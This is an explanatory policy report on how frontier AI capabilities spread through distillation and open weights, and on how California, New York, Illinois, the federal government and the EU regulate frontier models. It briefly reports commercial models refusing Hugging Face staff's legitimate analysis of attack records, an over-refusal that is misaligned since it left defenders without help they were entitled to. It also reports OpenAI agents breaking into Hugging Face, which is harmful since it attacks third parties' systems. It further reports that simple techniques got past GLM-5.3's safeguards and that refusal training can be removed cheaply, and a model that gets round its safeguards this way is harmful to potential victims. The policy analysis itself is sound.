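A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but most forbid competitors from doing it. Weight security does not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the same service as any customer. The model's owner has to detect suspicious accounts instead, and the copier can spread its requests over thousands of accounts.

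According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), may have been an illegal distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. It is hard to establish how much copying contributed to the Chinese models, and a developer that copies still needs computing power and skilled staff.

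### How far open-weight models trail

Z.ai publishes its model weights, so it has nothing left to secure. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. The House committee estimates that removing the safeguards from a recent Z.ai model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

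The time between the release of a closed model and an open one with similar abilities is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2 and several closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. The hardest task described was a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, ran its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate, as does Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses an index of general ability.

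| Source and date | Ability | Open model | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
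| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. The October figure suggests it did not keep narrowing, though the two groups used different tests. All these estimates start from the date a closed model was released. As Raschka notes, companies may have had equally good unreleased models earlier, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

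Open-weight models can also catch up in one dangerous ability while still trailing on average. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the study's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison, but CAISI independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

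Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments, did take some precautions. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, it shared the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is very little time to repair software, and Z.ai could not extend the delay once the weights were public.

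### American companies and Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on 20 November 2026 about American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April and cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies chose the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

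Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that one of them, embedded in a larger system, would take six months to replace. The lawmakers compare this reliance with that of American phone networks on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which they bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

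The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops cooperating. But other companies can build a downloaded model into their products under a new name, which makes it harder to trace than a radio mast. The chairmen also worry that these models may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect.

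The chairmen's remedies would do little about misuse. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require companies to list the AI in their products, and build competitive American open models. A criminal who wants to attack a bank could still download GLM-5.3, and an American open model of similar ability would be just as easy to misuse. The chairmen do discuss this danger, citing breaches at several South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

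### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that withholding a model mostly hurts defenders, because a state agency can steal the weights, distil the model or develop its own, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually can't. There are far more such defenders than any company could select for access, and they know their own systems, so a programme that admits a few dozen large firms leaves much of the world's software uncovered.

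They can also point to an emergency in which the restrictions hindered the response. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence from outside companies. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on commercial models, with a vetted model on the defender's own computers as a backup. Not everyone needs to be able to download that backup, but someone has to give the defender a copy.

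For independent researchers, open weights solve the access problem that Charnock and colleagues described. Anyone can inspect the model's internal computations, retrain it or repeat someone else's experiment without asking the company whose claims they are testing. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. Users also get privacy, lower costs and a model that no company can change or withdraw. Commey adds that withholding weights protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it protects the public, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of a company that says its model is too dangerous to share.

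The record since GLM-5.3's release supports some of this. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the Mythos weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been out for more than a month by then, with little public sign of disaster. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert's follow-up at the end of the month, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), mostly kept to the original view, but Lambert was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Many of the discoveries also came from people trying to repair the software. The worst predictions had not come true after two months, but that is too short a time to settle the matter.

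The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it and send the fix to every user. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and most people would gain no protection from a model that explains how to make a virus. An open model that substantially helped novices with laboratory work would therefore be harder to justify than GLM-5.3, and its developer could not withdraw it after release.

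### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's paper turns the dispute into a mathematical model. Sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a rate of λ_S per year, by any route from theft to a foreign release. Ordinary defenders do so at a rate of λ_D. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Immediate release raises that chance to 1, so the capability it adds for each group is

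q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to that group. If q is the same for both, release adds more for whichever group would have waited longer. The main condition follows from this. Withholding gives attackers an advantage in access over defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D, and it favours defenders when λ_D is greater.

In Commey's baseline, attackers find substitutes for a withheld model at a rate (λ_S) of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate (λ_D) of 0.70, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After a year of withholding, 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders, so withholding hurts defenders more. If λ_S were 0.2 and λ_D were 1.5, the share of attackers with access only because of release would be 3.7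 times the share of defenders.

This does not settle whether to release the weights. Commey's model also includes opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, who could not get a substitute on their own. For them λ is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. Commey then adds the harm they do, the legitimate work that safeguards obstruct, the benefits of wide access and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. With the baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model for 1.72 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, and permanent control is clearly worse.

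A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get a substitute. Commey gives an example in which repairs take two years on average and attackers need three months to get a substitute. With a one-year head start, defenders finish first only 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited head start hardly improves their odds.

Commey says the numbers are illustrative, and the ranking of policies depends heavily on them. Permanent control was the best policy in 7.7 per cent of the cases tried with a narrow range of assumptions and in 32.3 per cent with a wide one. The measured lag of open models does not supply the missing values either, because a small hospital may be unable to run a model that a spy agency starts using the day it is released. Commey's model is most useful as a list of what a developer should have to estimate before claiming that withholding an AI model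 gains time.

### Why binding security rules are rare

The EU requires cybersecurity for the most capable models, but few other governments have followed. Such rules would seem easier to pass than restrictions on release, because almost nobody defends the theft of model weights and a security rule need not stop any company from selling its product.

Governments have probably been slow to require strong security for model weights partly because companies already want to protect their trade secrets, so a legal duty can look unnecessary. But a company will spend only as much as a theft would cost it, and the public could lose far more. It is also hard to choose which security level (SL) to require. SL2 or SL3 would not stop a determined state, while requiring SL5 would effectively ban any model the law covered until somebody worked out how to reach that level. Inspectors would need security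 clearances and rare skills, and their findings would have to stay mostly secret.

Security rules also tend to miss the other ways capabilities spread. ARI, an American advocacy group that supports mandatory testing, points out that current oversight mostly concerns what each developer does with its own models, while capabilities also spread through published research, open weights and unauthorised distillation. Even if a company secured its weights perfectly, someone else might release a similar open model within months.

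Open weights are the most awkward problem for anyone drafting a security law. Exempting open models would let a developer avoid every security requirement by publishing its model, which is the least secure thing it could do. Applying the requirements to them would ban the open release of dangerous models, which lawmakers were trying to avoid. RAND left this choice out of its scheme by covering only models whose weights someone has already decided to protect, but a legislature would have to decide which models those are.

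## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill had no exemption for open-weight models, but its shutdown requirement covered only copies that developers still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but let them decide whether to release a model.

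### SB 1047's ban on risky releases

SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by retraining one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency would have updated the computing figures every year from 2027.

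If there was an "unreasonable risk" that such a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The same amount of harm also counted if a model caused it by acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

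No official had to approve a release, so this was not licensing. The developer would make the first judgement and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could sue and ask a court for an order.

Before training began, the developer would also have had to protect the model against theft, including by sophisticated attackers, ensure it could be shut down promptly, and write a safety protocol precise enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and cloud companies would have had to identify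 any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those fines were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024), summed up most of the required safeguards as having a policy, publishing it and following it. The release ban went further, because a developer could break it even while fully following its own policy.

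### The vote and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's entry on the act. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed it, as did the Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and said the bill would have endangered the state's position as the global centre of the industry.

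In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. Third, the governor wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He still agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing.

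The first objection is fair, and the Frontier Model Forum says much the same about compute thresholds, but it is a reason to cover more models, while the second is a reason to ask less of those already covered. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a press release on the veto (2024) that the governor was criticising it both for not going far enough and for going too far. The second objection also fits this kind of danger badly, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so even if most customers use it to write emails. Newsom's request for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, when little existed, although the laboratory trial of 2025 has since shown that good evidence arrives slowly and can be inconclusive.

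A year later Newsom signed a law that had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied regardless of how customers used a model. This suggests he objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to which models it covered.

### What survived in SB 53

When Newsom announced the veto, he promised to work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a replacement. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener then added transparency requirements to another bill, SB 53, whose text cites the group's principles. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

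California's SB 53 places most of its duties on frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company. However, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework's content. If developers materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

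A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and the law's fines do not apply to them.

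Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's summary, notes that earlier proposals would have included a "kill switch" and outside audits. Some of the provisions that survived are also much narrower than they look:

- **Incidents.** Under SB 1047 a developer would have had to report stolen weights if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53 a theft is reportable only once it has led to death or injury. A company that lost its weights to a foreign spy agency could keep quiet until someone was hurt.
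- **Hacking.** SB 1047 counted cyberattacks that a model carried out and those for which it gave precise instructions. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a model that builds hacking tools for a person to use seems to be outside it.
- **Whistleblowers.** SB 1047 protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. SB 53's protections are for staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Anyone else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

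The maximum fine also fell, to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. SB 1047's fines would have grown with the cost of training, so a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined $100 million for a first violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The first version was closer to SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that it would have barred releases that posed certain risks. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) says it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE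 Act*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the agreement replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and created a new oversight office. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original provisions with a version largely word for word the same as SB 53. It removes the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level.

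In some ways the amended act is still stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and they must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks. The oversight office, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, can add reporting rules without a new law, and the large developers pay its costs. But the act has no whistleblower section.

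A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no power under the act to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois copied this registration scheme and most of the other two laws in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act also requires a yearly outside audit, which California had dropped and New York does not require. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it can forbid copying or note-taking. It must also publish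 a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Illinois attorney general can see only the redacted version, whereas SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report on request.

The audit covers whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own framework. An auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework.

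| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training computing | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the most duties | All developers of covered models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
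| Harm that counts | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Developer chooses the content and must follow it | Same, described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
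| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees generally, and some contractors and advisers | Staff who manage critical risks | None in the act | Staff who manage critical risks |
| Registration | None | None | Every two years | Yearly |
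| Maximum fine | 10% of training computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can the state stop a dangerous release? | Yes, through a court | No | No | No |

### Disclosure instead of restriction

Only California's frontier law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to be enforced, and no fine under it is publicly known. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California laws. The state sued OpenAI in November, and the first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public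 nuisance.

For anyone who wants the state to have a say when a model tests as dangerous, these three laws are much weaker than SB 1047. That bill would have let a court judge the release by a standard the developer had not written. The new laws let a developer release a model however bad the test results are, as long as the developer's own framework allows it and the developer summarises the results honestly.

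The laws also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can face a fine for releasing a model it promised to withhold, and it can avoid that risk by never making the promise. A company can also withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the change and its reasons on time. Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' frameworks low scores, which suggests that many of them contain few promises specific enough to break.

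SB 1047's ban might have achieved less than its supporters hoped. The bill did not quantify "unreasonable risk", and Anthropic's staff could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold. A judge would have had to interpret the same ambiguous results with less expertise. The ban would probably have mattered most when a developer ignored clear evidence, or when its lawyers insisted on better safeguards because they feared a lawsuit.

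The laws do create some new duties. A large developer in California can now be fined for ignoring its own framework or for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. This makes the law easy for those companies to obey, but it also prevents competitors from gaining an advantage by publishing nothing.

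*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The record so far partly supports this. Illinois added an audit requirement less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and doing so would have been harder without a law to copy. But disclosure will be slow to give legislators the evidence Newsom wanted, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are confidential, and the first anonymised summaries of incidents are due in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

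Disclosure is a workable first step, but it is no substitute for the power that SB 1047 would have given the state. SB 53 states that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and SB 1047 would have made that care a legal duty.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Even these modest laws have met opposition in Washington. Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 it considered a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI developers for ten years (PYMNTS, 2025), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban.

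President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the federal government can override state AI laws without Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic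 Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this. Its director, Alan Butler, had earlier said that the president has none either. An executive order can direct government lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but a state law stays in force until Congress or a court overrides it.

Lawsuits may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law before any court ruled on it. The broad law, passed in 2024, was aimed mainly at discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not at frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a weaker law that EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements. Whether or not the lawsuits were the reason, other states will have noticed that defending an AI law can mean fighting the federal government.

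The case for a single national rule is strong in principle. A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up making policy for people who cannot vote there. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. Companies also dislike complying with several sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork".

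The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weak for the three frontier laws. Their definitions are almost identical, and a company could meet most of their requirements with one framework, a 72-hour reporting rule, two short registrations and a yearly audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have created "essentially a national framework". All three laws also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule once one exists, and Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of the whole act if the federal rule included audits. The complaint could become stronger, because New York's office can add its own requirements and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

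Supporters of state laws mostly argue that nobody else is acting. In 2024, Wiener cited "continuing paralysis" in Congress, and the Daily Herald reported that Pritzker said before signing the Illinois bill in 2026 that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market, enough to influence how companies behave everywhere. The moratorium proposed in 2025 strengthened their case, because it would have suspended the states' rules for ten years without replacing them with a federal safety standard.

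Congress has since become less inclined to override state AI laws. A House draft bill from June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, but Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). By November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal law. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

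## The European Union's binding rules for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict a dangerous model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. California, New York and Illinois left this power out of their laws. The Commission gained it on 2 August 2026. By early December it had announced no restriction or fine against any developer of a general-purpose model under these rules, though it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

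### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore still fall under the rules, but only after someone had identified that ability.

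A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The Commission may therefore hear about a model while it is still in training. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties.

Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four of those duties. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Act does not define "adequate" or set a limit on acceptable risk.

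### The Code of Practice, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned these duties into procedures. Nine independent experts led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which is voluntary and applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Developers that sign must write a safety framework, similar to those companies already had, and apply it to each model.

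The developer first identifies the risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others. For each risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Anthropic signed the Code, so it still has to assess cyberattack risks for EU purposes, although its own policy no longer covers them.

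Next, the company compares the results with risk tiers, which work like the capability thresholds in company frameworks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and each set must include at least one tier the model has not reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk they will accept but must do so in advance, which is meant to stop them from relaxing the standard just before a launch.

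If the developer finds that any systemic risk is unacceptable, it must hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists filtered training data and staged access among the possible safeguards. The rule covers continued development as well as release, so as written it resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped. But Anthropic's old policy specified the safeguards that each level required, whereas the Code leaves the developer to argue that its safeguards are enough.

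For security, the developer must say which attackers its protections are meant to stop, including insiders and criminals. The Code does not require any particular RAND security level. The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights. Publishing the weights still counts as a release, so the developer must first find the risk acceptable, and it should take into account that it cannot recall the copies.

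Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers could come to rely on the second exception, since few organisations can do this work. Developers must assign responsibility for the risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), each of which needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

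The developer puts its findings in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The Code allows a short delay in submitting the full report if the developer sends an interim version, so the AI Office may not yet have all the details when the public starts using the model.

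After release, the deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious injury. Theft of the model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if it has hurt no one, whereas California's SB 53 covers such theft only if it has hurt someone.

### Who signed, and who refused

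By August 2025, 26 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on dangerous capabilities. It called other parts of the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach.

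A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act, and *Article 55* requires it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. By refusing, Meta gave up a ready-made way to comply and would have to persuade the AI Office that its own method was good enough. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The August 2025 list of signatories included no Chinese company, which is a significant gap given how capable Chinese open-weight models have become at hacking.

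### What the AI Office can do

For its first year the Act imposed duties that nobody could enforce. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the enforcement powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92* and *Article 93* set the conditions for using the most important ones.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
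|---|---|
| Request information | To check whether a developer is complying |
| Evaluate a model, with access to it and to source code | If the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
| Require risk-reduction measures | If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
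| Make a developer's promises binding | If the developer offers them during formal talks |
| Fine a developer | For breaking the rules or refusing a request; up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law, mostly left these rules alone, though critics had feared it would weaken them before anyone had enforced them. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It did not change the classification of systemic-risk models, their developers' duties, when those duties apply or the powers in the table. It did postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring,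 to December 2027, or to August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product.

One amendment removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Under the new wording, the Commission assesses the Code and publishes its opinion, so it has lost one route to extending the Code to companies that refused to sign. The omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect company premises and impose daily penalties, but these powers apply to AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, and not to the duties on the underlying model.

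### A model that passes its developer's hacking threshold

In the earlier hypothetical case, a developer's model took control of a copied company network in three attempts out of ten. The rules would give that developer a fairly clear list of things to do. Its framework might have a risk tier for models that can take over an ordinary company network without human help. METR's template for frameworks under the Code includes a similar example, a tier for models that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by themselves.

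The model has reached the tier, but that does not automatically ban its release. The developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable once it has added safeguards. It might conclude that general release is too dangerous but that closely monitored access for vetted security teams is acceptable. It would also have to better protect the weights and bring in outside evaluators. If the evaluators take the 20 business days that the Code treats as a normal minimum, they will need four of the six weeks left before launch. The developer then sends its Model Report and can begin the limited release.

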